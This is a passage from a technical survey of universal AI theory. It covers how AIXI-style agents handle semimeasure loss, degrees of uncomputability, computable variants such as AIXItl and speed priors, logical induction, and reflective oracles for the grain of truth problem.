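3. Collect the probability measures $p$ on infinite sequences for which $p(S) \ge \nu(S)$ for every set $S$. These form the core of $\nu$. Informally, one gets a member of the core by taking the probability of each finite string and spreading it in any way over that string's infinite continuations. In the example, the next symbol is 0 with a probability anywhere between 1/2 and 3/4.

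The core is a credal set, a set of distributions that together represent one state of partial knowledge. An agent still needs a single number for each policy, and Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a payoff $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^{\infty}\nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

If $f$ can be negative, one adds a constant to make it non-negative and subtracts the constant again at the end.

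Suppose a bet pays 10 if the next symbol is 0 and 4 if it is 1. The payoff is certain to reach any level $b$ up to 4, and it reaches each level between 4 and 10 with probability 1/2. The integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 1/2 = 7. One gets the same answer by giving the missing quarter to the symbol 1, which pays less: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the prizes change places, the integral is 4 + 6 × 1/4 = 5.5, and the missing quarter now goes to the symbol 0. No single probability for the next symbol gives both values. A theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler shows that, for bounded payoffs and semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral is always the expectation under the worst member of the core:

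$$\oint f\,d\nu = \min_{p \in \text{Core}(\nu)} \int f\,dp$$

Wyeth and Hutter prove that when the payoff is the discounted sum of rewards, this worst-case value equals the recursive value function if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them zero. The worst continuation of a finite history is then an endless run of zeros, which adds nothing to the payoff, just as if the history had ended. So if a reward of 0 is possible in the perilous environment, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 under either interpretation.

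Subtracting 3 from every reward again makes the possible rewards −3, −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is worth −2, as before. An agent that always takes action 2 gets −1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and in the worst case it gets −3 otherwise. The −1 rewards contribute −1/3 and the −3 rewards contribute −3 × (1 − 1/3) = −2, for a total of −7/3. The agent still prefers action 1, because the lowest possible reward has shifted by the same amount as the others.

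The worst-case value of action 2 depends on which rewards are possible. Wyeth and Hutter note that their example as stated has no reward of 0, so this value is higher than 2/3. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The agent then prefers the "perilous" action, since even its worst outcome gives as much reward as action 1.

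Any agent that evaluates its ignorance in this way can also be described as one whose history may end. It maximises ordinary expected utility under $P$ and values each finite history as much as its worst infinite continuation. The converse is false. For example, an agent that has rewards of −1 and −2 and counts death as zero values an ending above every possible continuation, and no worst case over continuations can produce that preference.

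### Computing the worst case, and reasons to doubt it

Wyeth and Hutter aim to extend AIXI, which originally only sums rewards, to almost any utility function over histories. They require the function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent that does not discount gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. It can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

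A theorem about computability also favours the worst-case rule. If utilities are non-negative and one can approximate both the utilities and the probabilities of histories from below, then the same is true of the worst-case value of a policy and the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves. When a program prints another symbol after a pause, some unallocated probability turns into a definite forecast, which never lowers the worst case.

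The result may fail if finite histories have their own utilities. The probability that the sequence ends exactly after $x$ is $\nu(x)$ minus the total probability of its one-step continuations. The estimates of both terms rise, but their difference can rise or fall. For example, if rewards are negative and death has value zero, the estimated value falls each time a program turns out to print another percept.

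Even with rising estimates, the agent can't tell which of two actions is better, since either estimate may still increase. The best available procedure makes provisional choices and revises them. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that for the recursive value function, some procedure of this kind eventually settles on a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for such pessimism, but Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, has argued for it.

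Wyeth mentions a possible technical reason. The universal distribution includes short programs that follow the expected course of events up to some simply described moment and then produce the worst percepts available. If those percepts are computable, the distribution already gives a high probability to the worst continuation from that moment. But the same argument applies to the best continuation, so it suggests something closer to the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

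A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a milder pessimism. An agent cannot steer the parts of the future it is completely ignorant about, so they will probably turn out about average, which is much worse than an outcome the agent has optimised. This is a good reason to expect less where an agent's model stops predicting, but not to plan for the worst case, which may be far below the average.

### Rescaling what is left

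Ray Solomonoff did not think that the missing probability told a predictor anything. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, dismisses the programs that stop printing as producing no useful output. The remedy is to divide their share among the programs that do print a next symbol, in proportion to the existing forecasts:

$$M'(\epsilon) = 1, \qquad M'(x0) = M'(x)\,\frac{M(x0)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

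and likewise for $x1$. On the machine with three programs, rescaling turns the forecasts of 1/2 and 1/4 after 01 into 2/3 and 1/3, and the bet that pays 10 or 4 is now worth 8.

In *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008), Solomonoff interprets these numbers with a sampling procedure. The universal machine receives random bits until its output matches the data, and then more random bits until it prints one more symbol. Over many such runs, excluding those that never print another symbol, the relative frequencies of 0 and 1 as the next symbol are the rescaled forecast.

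The case for rescaling is strong for pure prediction. A forecast can be checked only if a next symbol appears, and $M'$ never gives the observed symbols a lower probability than $M$ does. This lowers the guaranteed limit on the total error of its forecasts. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) notes that predicting with $M'$ is no harder than predicting with $M$, and proves that $M'$ learns some patterns that $M$ can miss. Rescaling also helps agents that seek information. Without it, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, such an agent can mistake uncertainty about whether the sequence will end for knowledge it could gain.

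Rescaling can be disastrous for an agent that makes plans. In the perilous environment, it makes the agent treat action 2 as certain to give a reward of 2, even if the action would end the sequence 999 times in 1,000. The table shows the value of always taking action 2 under each treatment. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1 with the original rewards and −2 after the subtraction, under every treatment.

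| Treatment of the missing probability | Original rewards | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Worst continuation, if a reward of 0 was possible | 2/3 | −7/3 |
| Worst continuation, if only 1 and 2 were possible | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| Rescaling | 2 | −1 |

There is also more than one way to rescale. Suppose hypothesis A gives probability 0.8 to the next symbol being 0, hypothesis B gives probability 0.4 to it being 1, and both leave the remaining probability unassigned. With equal weights, the mixture gives 0.4 to 0 and 0.2 to 1, which Solomonoff's method rescales to 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth suggests it might be more natural to rescale each hypothesis separately. A would then be certain of 0 and B certain of 1, so the mixture would give each symbol 1/2. Solomonoff chose his method mainly because it makes $M'(x)$ as large as possible compared with $M(x)$.

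Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that nothing needs repair. If a black box falls to Earth and starts stamping 0s and 1s on a tape, three things can happen next: it stamps a 0, stamps a 1, or never stamps anything again. Solomonoff's problem arises only because he tried to divide the probability between the first two. If a forecast covers all three, the missing probability is the probability that the output has ended.

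Campbell mainly argues that $M$ then works for more sources. It stays within a constant factor of every computable semimeasure, including those for boxes that may stop, whereas $M'$ gives stopping zero probability. Real processes stop, and Campbell points out that, according to physics, even the universe will end. A good predictor should sometimes be able to predict when a process will stop. The statistician Chris Wallace imagined a process that prints data about every stable isotope in order of atomic weight, finishing with lead-208. Someone who has read enough of the list should expect it to finish there. Campbell also objects that rescaling complicates the theory and that $M'$, unlike $M$, is not lower semicomputable. Lattimore and colleagues' point largely answers this last objection, because a predictor needs conditional probabilities, and those are equally hard to compute for both.

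The wider guarantee is of limited use. As with Martin and colleagues' surviving agent, no new symbol can raise the odds of the hypothesis that the source may stop, relative to the hypothesis that it prints the same symbols and continues. The prediction that the list will end at lead-208 has to come from the prior, which may favour a program that stops there over one that continues with something arbitrary.

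Campbell's observer also stands outside the box and can see that the tape is blank. If the observer records "no new symbol" at every step, a program that prints this record forever describes a dead box with no missing probability. An agent cannot do the same for an event that ends all its own percepts, because it would not be there to record the blank. Campbell's argument is therefore most convincing when the sequence contains everything the agent will ever perceive, which is the case Martin and colleagues call death.

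## What is lost if every hypothesis must be a program that finishes?

If an agent's hypotheses always supplied a next percept, the agent would never have to decide what missing probability means. But by the diagonal argument, no algorithm can list every computable world of this kind, so a designer who insists on such hypotheses has to leave some worlds out. The designer can stop programs at a deadline, give slow programs less weight, or use a language in which every program finishes. Whether any of these restrictions is worthwhile depends partly on how far the unrestricted theory is from being computable.

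### Degrees of uncomputability

Suppose we want to know whether a program halts. One procedure is to answer "no", start running the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, and from some point on it is right. But while the answer is "no", we can't tell whether it will change. A quantity is limit computable if some procedure gives estimates that eventually come as close as we like to the true value and stay that close, even if nothing signals when this has happened.

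Harder problems require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. The table combines results from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* and *On the Computability of AIXI*.

| What we want to compute | Level | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| A policy within a chosen margin of the best, for a known environment that never falls silent | Computable | It finishes with an answer as accurate as we ask for |
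| The universal probability $M(x)$ | Lower semicomputable | Its estimates only rise, with no known point at which they are close enough |
| Predictions from $M$, rescaled or not; an AIXI policy within a chosen margin of the best | Limit computable | Its estimates may rise and fall before they settle, and nothing signals that they have settled |
| Predictions from the measure mixture; AIXI's exactly best policy | One level higher | It can approximate the answer in the limit if it has a halting oracle |
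| AIXI's exactly best policy, if value conditions on surviving forever | Two levels higher | It also needs an oracle for programs that themselves use a halting oracle |

For AIXI's exactly optimal policies, these levels are only upper bounds. An exactly optimal policy is harder to find than a nearly optimal one because two actions may be equally good. If their estimated values are 0.5003 and 0.4998, further computation may separate the estimates or bring them closer, but it can never confirm that the true values are equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

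Predictions from the measure mixture are harder to compute than those from $M$ because running a program can never confirm that it will print forever. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond that level. A nearly optimal AIXI meets this requirement, but the requirement is lenient. Sterkenburg points out that limit computability does not ensure that the next estimate is better than the last.

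*On the Computability of AIXI* also proves that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose a program implements AIXI's policy. Another program can then run that policy and act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows it, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. This environment is in AIXI's class, with some weight $w$. As the zeros accumulate, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward falls below $w$. But its estimate for deviating must be at least $w$, because this environment still has at least that weight and gives the maximum reward after a deviation. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The same construction shows that for any computable agent, there is a computable environment that gives it no reward forever, but would have given it the maximum reward at every step after a deviation.

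### Programs with a deadline

The most direct restriction keeps AIXI's formula but mixes only hypotheses of at most $l$ bits that respond within $t$ steps of computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) finds this version useless in practice. With two actions and two percepts, planning 20 steps ahead requires evaluating about a trillion futures under each of up to $2^l$ programs. Even then, the agent is guaranteed only to do as well as planners that also search every future by brute force. In chess, such a planner plays very badly under a reasonable time limit.

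Hutter's AIXItl therefore searches through policies instead of hypotheses:

1. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits. At every step it outputs an action and a rating, which is its claim about how much reward it can expect under AIXI's full mixture.
2. AIXItl checks every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the candidates for which some proof establishes that they never overrate themselves.
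3. At each step it runs all the remaining candidates for at most $t$ steps of computation, gives a rating of 0 to any that have not finished, and takes the action with the highest rating.

Its rating is then always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has such a proof. The time per action is proportional to $2^l \cdot t$. If $l$ is 50 and each candidate gets a millisecond, running them one after another takes about 36,000 years for a single action. The search for proofs comes first and should take even longer, since Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs.

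AIXItl still allows slow worlds, because the ratings refer to the full mixture, which includes them. A proof can establish what a slow program will print without running it, for example by showing that a longer and faster program prints the same digits of $\pi$. But AIXItl cannot use a program's skill if nothing can be proved about it. A chess program that wins almost every game, but has no proof of how well it will do, has to rate itself 0. AIXItl will then choose a mediocre program with a provable rating of 0.01 instead.

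Hutter's example of encrypted messages shows that a simple world can be too slow to compute for an agent with limited time. AIXI can learn to decrypt the messages from very little data, because "find the prime factors of the public key and use them" is a short rule, though it is extremely slow to apply. AIXItl could find the factors during its initial search only if that search ran for an impractically long time.

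Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as all its limits grow. Wyeth and Hutter say this is provable when the values have rising estimates, though the result also depends on the strength of the proof system. The worst-case values of the last section have such estimates under suitable conditions.

### Languages without endless loops

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) drops AIXItl's limits on program length and running time, and uses a language in which every program finishes, however long it takes. One example is a typed lambda calculus, whose rules for combining expressions exclude programs that run forever. (Katayama's comparison treats AIXItl's limits as limits on hypotheses, which fits Hutter's first version better than the one that uses proofs.) The class of hypotheses is infinite, but long programs have so little weight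 that a finite calculation gives the value of each action to any desired accuracy. If two actions had equal value, the agent could still compare digits forever, so Katayama changes the prior weights by tiny random amounts, which ensures that the agent always reaches a decision with probability one.

This class must also omit some computable world. Suppose we number the programs in the language, and on day $n$ a lamp does the opposite of what program $n$ predicts for that day. An ordinary computer can control the lamp, because every program it has to run finishes. But each program $n$ is wrong about the lamp on day $n$, so no program in the language predicts the lamp correctly on every day.

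Katayama replies that the real world never completes an arbitrarily long computation between two observations. A physical computer calculates one step at a time, so a hypothesis only has to describe the next step. If the agent observes the lamp every second, a program in the language can describe the lamp's computer as it runs and predict "no result yet" until a result appears. This is a good reply for worlds that run on a clock. But it does not make the agent practical to run, since Katayama gives no bound on the computing time and the agent has to simulate many candidate worlds at every step.

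In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a working approximation of AIXI that restricts the hypotheses much further. It uses context trees, which predict the next symbol from the last few. Updating them takes a small, fixed amount of work per symbol. Katayama objects that context trees amount to tables and so cannot generalise.

Such a class misses patterns like the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. A predictor that sees only the last eight symbols can't tell how far it is into a long run. It learns to guess 0 and misses the 1 at the end of every run, making about 1,400 mistakes in the first million symbols. If a program of 150 bits prints the sequence, $M$ makes at most 150 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

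### Penalising slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, has no deadline. It rests on the postulate that everything that takes longer than $t$ to compute should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to $t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a variant of their own. If program $p$ has $\ell(p)$ bits and takes $t(p,x)$ steps to print $x$, the variant is

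$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's version uses $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ but is otherwise the same up to a constant factor.

Suppose two programs print the data so far. The short one is 20 bits long and takes $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion. The fast one is 35 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand.

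| Prior | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-35}$ | 32,768 to 1 for the short one |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-45}$ | 32 to 1 for the fast one |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-80}$ | 1,024 to 1 for the short one |

No program has weight zero, but the penalty grows as the history gets longer. If a program of 100 bits takes $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols of the true sequence, then by the doubling argument the variant makes at most $100 + \log_2 n^2$ mistakes. That is about 140 in the first million symbols, compared with at most 100 for $M$. But if the program takes $2^n$ steps, its weight halves with every symbol and the limit becomes $100 + n$, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of symbols. A world with a short but exponentially slow law may therefore look no more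 predictable to the variant than coin tosses.

The speed priors also differ from $M$ in what they imply about further search. According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), if the data came from the speed prior, there would be almost no chance of finding a better compression than the best one so far. This is a substantial assumption about the world that $M$ does not make.

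Filan and colleagues' algorithms take exponential time to compute Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time to compute the variant. Ignoring constants, doubly exponential time for a history of ten symbols means $2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits. No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one did, we could use its forecasts to quickly compute a sequence that contradicts all of them, but both priors eventually predict every quickly computable sequence well. If the world is computable in polynomial time, approximating Schmidhuber's prior on the world's history takes only polynomial time, while approximating the variant still takes exponential time.

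The variant needs more computation, but it can learn worlds that involve chance, provided an algorithm can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior cannot. A program that prints $n$ particular coin tosses has to contain about $n$ bits. Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice, so it gives each outcome a weight of about $4^{-n}$ when the true probability is $2^{-n}$.

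Vladimir Vovk published a predictor in 1989 that needs less computation. It runs in polynomial time, but its user has to fix a time limit for the hypotheses in advance. If the limit is $n^2$ steps, the predictor may never learn a world that needs $n^3$ steps.

The speed priors also leave some probability missing, because a program's share shrinks as its running time grows, even if the program never stops printing. An agent that interpreted this loss as a chance of death would be assigning probability to an event that none of its hypotheses predicts, so rescaling the probabilities seems more sensible here.

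### Can a smaller class escape the dilemma?

Neth's dilemma for Solomonoff prediction is that the arbitrary choice of universal machine stops mattering in the long run for $M$, which nobody can compute, but may matter forever for computable approximations to it. If translating between two machines takes a 50-bit program, each machine's distribution gives every string at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability the other does. Anything with positive probability under one distribution therefore has positive probability under the other, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their forecasts converge.

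Computable approximations have no such protection. Any approximation that gives proper probabilities has a diagonal sequence, which is computable but which the approximation never learns. Call the approximation $Q$ and its diagonal sequence $D$, and let a second predictor $P$ give half its weight to $Q$ and half to $D$. $P$ is also computable. If the actual sequence is $D$, then after 14 symbols $P$ gives the next one a probability above 0.999, while $Q$ always gives it less than 0.6, so the two never agree even though they receive the same evidence. A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart generalizes this. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they share more evidence.

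A defender can therefore have convergence or computability, but not both. One might object that the agent's real prior is $M$ itself and the approximations are only used to calculate it, but Neth doubts that any physical system can have an uncomputable prior, because it is unclear what about the system would make such a prior its own.

By restricting the class of hypotheses, a designer can have both convergence and computability. If two agents mix the same list of computable measures, they assign probability zero to the same events, whatever positive weights they choose, so their forecasts converge. With suitable weights, both mixtures are computable. But the list omits some computable worlds, and the agents have to agree in advance that the true world is not one of those. The designer now has to make an arbitrary choice of class instead of machine. This is acceptable to anyone who thinks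 that a prior should express substantive opinions about the world, as subjective Bayesians do, but it defeats the purpose of a universal prior.

For the speed prior, Filan and colleagues allow one universal machine to take polynomially longer than another to run the same program. The ratio between the speed priors for two such machines may then grow without limit, so the usual argument for convergence does not apply. Whichever of these machines is used, their variant of the prior still makes only logarithmically many mistakes in any deterministic world that is computable in polynomial time.

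Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, defends requiring computability on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If no computer could satisfy a norm even with unlimited time and memory, it is not a norm for real agents. This rules out $M$ as a rule that anyone ought to follow, but not the speed prior, even though no real agent can carry out a doubly exponential calculation either. Lopez-Wild ignores limits on time and memory because they vary from agent to agent, and a theory of rationality should be general. That is a reason to study computable agents, but the principle that "ought" implies "can" gives no reason to require only computability.

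### Prices for mathematical sentences

All these methods restrict or penalise programs, but an agent using them must still run a program to find out what it predicts. Another response to limited computation is to let the agent be uncertain about what a program will print before the program finishes. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time. The sentences include "this program prints 1 on day 1,000", so the agent can estimate the result of a long calculation without finishing it, and without a complete program for the world.

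*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction using a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if false, and the share's price today is the probability the agent currently assigns to the sentence. The agent is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

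Suppose a program prints an even number for every input $n$, but proving this for a particular $n$ takes $2^n$ steps. If the market kept offering shares in such sentences for 50 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy another. The trader would earn without limit while never risking more than 50 cents. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so it can offer that price only finitely many times. The same argument applies to all prices below any fixed limit under a dollar, so the probabilities approach one long before the proofs arrive. If no fast strategy can distinguish the truth of a series of sentences from random, as with claims that certain distant digits of $\pi$ are 7, the probabilities approach the observed frequency, here about one in ten. The algorithm also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately.

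A logical inductor can be computable without contradicting the diagonal argument because its guarantee covers only patterns that polynomial-time traders can exploit, and computing its prices may take far longer than polynomial time.

The guarantee has two gaps for an agent that has to act. It sets no deadline for prices to become accurate, so the price of a sentence that matters today may be badly wrong. Traders can also take a great deal of money from the market before its prices improve, as long as the total stays finite.

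The other gap is in estimating the results of actions that the agent does not take. To estimate the result of going right, the agent can use the price of a bet on "the reward is 1" that traders cancel if the agent goes left. Suppose this price is 0.1, but going right would pay 1 nine times in ten. The agent goes left, the traders cancel their bets, and nobody can profit from the mistake, so the price need never change. A share in the sentence "if the agent goes right, it gets nothing" doesn't help, because that sentence is true whenever the agent goes left. The agent would have to go right occasionally to discover the mistake, and the criterion contains no rule for when to do so.

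## Can an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself?

AIXI can consider worlds that contain any computable agent, but not a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, and none of them reproduces AIXI's own choices, which depend on comparing predictions whose estimates may rise and fall. If two copies of AIXI play chess, each copy's environment includes the other, so it lies outside that copy's hypothesis class and the convergence theorems apply to neither copy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the worlds it considers.

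### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI receives its actions on a separate tape and predicts only its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change to this, an agent they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal distribution $M$ to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so that each hypothesis has to explain the actions and the percepts by the same rules. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on having taken it:

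$$M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = w_i\,\frac{\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The weights now depend on the action as well as on the past. Suppose that, under an optimistic hypothesis, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whichever way it goes. Under a pessimistic hypothesis, it goes left with probability 0.1 and gets nothing either way. With equal weights, AIXI would expect 0.5 from both actions. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left and 0.1 from going right, because going left is evidence for the optimistic hypothesis. It therefore goes left, although its action does not affect the reward under either hypothesis. This is an example of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that it takes that action, whereas causal decision theory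 counts only what an action causes.

Joint AIXI may also fail to learn very simple worlds. One example is an environment where each percept copies the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1. Using a theorem of Lattimore and colleagues, Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability $M$ assigns to the correct percept falls below a fixed bound less than 1 infinitely often. The probability of the whole sequence of percepts therefore shrinks to zero.

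In AIXI's class, "repeat the action" is a complete hypothesis. If it takes 20 bits to encode, AIXI's mixture never gives the run of echoes a probability below $2^{-20}$. In the joint class, a hypothesis must also predict the actions. The weight of "toss a coin for each action, then repeat it" halves at every step relative to any rival that predicted the action with certainty. A rival that predicts the echoes badly can therefore keep regaining weight by predicting the actions well.

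Rescaling $M$ so that its probabilities sum to one, as Solomonoff proposed, helps. If the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches one, whatever the agent does. The shortfall in the echo world is therefore probability that $M$ assigns to no percept, and it comes from programs that stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

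The negative theorem treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them, and it relies on an action sequence that no algorithm can produce. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Its actions still come from a process outside its hypothesis class, which makes guarantees hard to find.

### An oracle for questions about itself

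An agent's class of hypotheses can include the agent itself only if the hypotheses are as computationally powerful as the agent. Giving the hypotheses a halting oracle is not enough, because an ideal agent that reasons about programs with a halting oracle is still harder to compute than those programs. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

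Let $T$ be a program that reads a string $x$ and outputs 0 or 1, possibly after tossing coins and consulting the oracle. Write $\lambda_T(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0 \mid x)$ for the probabilities of the two outputs, which add up to less than one if $T$ may run forever. A question to the oracle has the form "does $T$ output 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$?", where $p$ is a fraction. In the version used by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, an oracle is reflective if for every $T$ and $x$ there is a number $q$ with

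$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-\lambda_T(0 \mid x)$$

such that the oracle follows three rules:

1. If $p$ is below $q$, it answers yes.
2. If $p$ is above $q$, it answers no.
3. If $p$ equals $q$, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, since the program would then always output 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is where the oracle may randomise. The same approach works for other thresholds. If the threshold is 0.3, the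 oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The number $q$ also determines how missing probability is divided between 0 and 1. After printing 01, the machine with three short programs continues with 0 with probability 1/2, with 1 with probability 1/4, and with nothing otherwise. For such a program, the oracle may fix $q$ anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. If $q$ is 0.3, the completed forecast is 0.3 for 1 and 0.7 for 0. Any program can find $q$ by asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, and ten questions narrow it down to an interval of length 1/1,024. Every program with access to the oracle therefore gets probabilities that add up to one, with no semimeasure loss. Rescaling would always give 1 a forecast of 1/3 here, but the oracle follows no such formula and may even complete two programs with the same output probabilities differently.

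Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all the questions the oracle can be asked. At stage $k$ it assigns answers to the first $k$ of them, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps and checks that nothing they have done contradicts the answers. It then refines the answers for stage $k+1$, and if no consistent refinement exists, it backtracks. Since each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

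A reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. One could try by writing a program that outputs 1 if a second program halts and otherwise runs forever, then asking the oracle whether the first program outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the second program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it doesn't halt, the first program outputs nothing, which leaves all the probability unassigned, and the oracle may still answer yes.

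### A grain of truth

An agent can belong to its own hypothesis class if its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The proof has to show that both parts of the agent, its world model and its policy, are in that class.

In the world model, Bayesian updating divides by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, which ordinary programs can estimate only from below. A program with the oracle can compute this probability to any accuracy by querying the oracle about its own completed forecasts, because a standard theorem lets a program obtain its own text. This isn't circular, since predicting the next symbol requires only the forecasts for earlier ones. For each hypothesis in the class, the completed forecasts give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, which is the only condition the convergence theorems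 require.

For the policy, the difficulty is ties, which an ordinary program can never confirm. The reflective agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If they are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are best. The agent's policy is thus exactly optimal and still belongs to the class. With a limit-computable oracle the policy is limit computable too, whereas the best known result for AIXI's exactly optimal policy is one level higher. Oddly, adding an uncomputable device to the hypotheses makes the ideal agent easier to approximate.

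The class contains every computable probability measure, and an algorithm can list its programs. The diagonal argument against such lists fails because the oracle can answer at random. The argument tries to defeat the mixture with a program that queries the oracle at every step about whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above one half, then prints the less likely symbol. This program is in the class, so the mixture has to learn to predict it, which it can do only if its forecast is exactly one half at every step from some point on. The oracle then answers at random, so the program prints random symbols.

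In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the payoffs of an endlessly repeated game and act optimally on their beliefs about one another. They showed that if each player's beliefs give some weight to what the others really do, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists then began looking for a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs over that class. Finding one is called the grain of truth problem.

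It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best reply to any mixture of their members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". But if one adds tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the problem in general. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three earlier authors, found that the 2016 paper's statement and proof of the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version were not quite correct, and they supply the missing construction. The players also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

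Matching pennies shows what the oracle contributes. Two players each show a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Rational players can't both predict each other's moves with certainty, because then both would win every round, so they have to randomise. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both sides look exactly equally good. In 2001 Foster and Young argued that tiny random changes to the payoffs would break such ties and prevent the players from learning to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting has only countably many games and strategies, so the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The value of each side also depends on how the oracle fills in missing probability, so the oracle can make the two values exactly equal.

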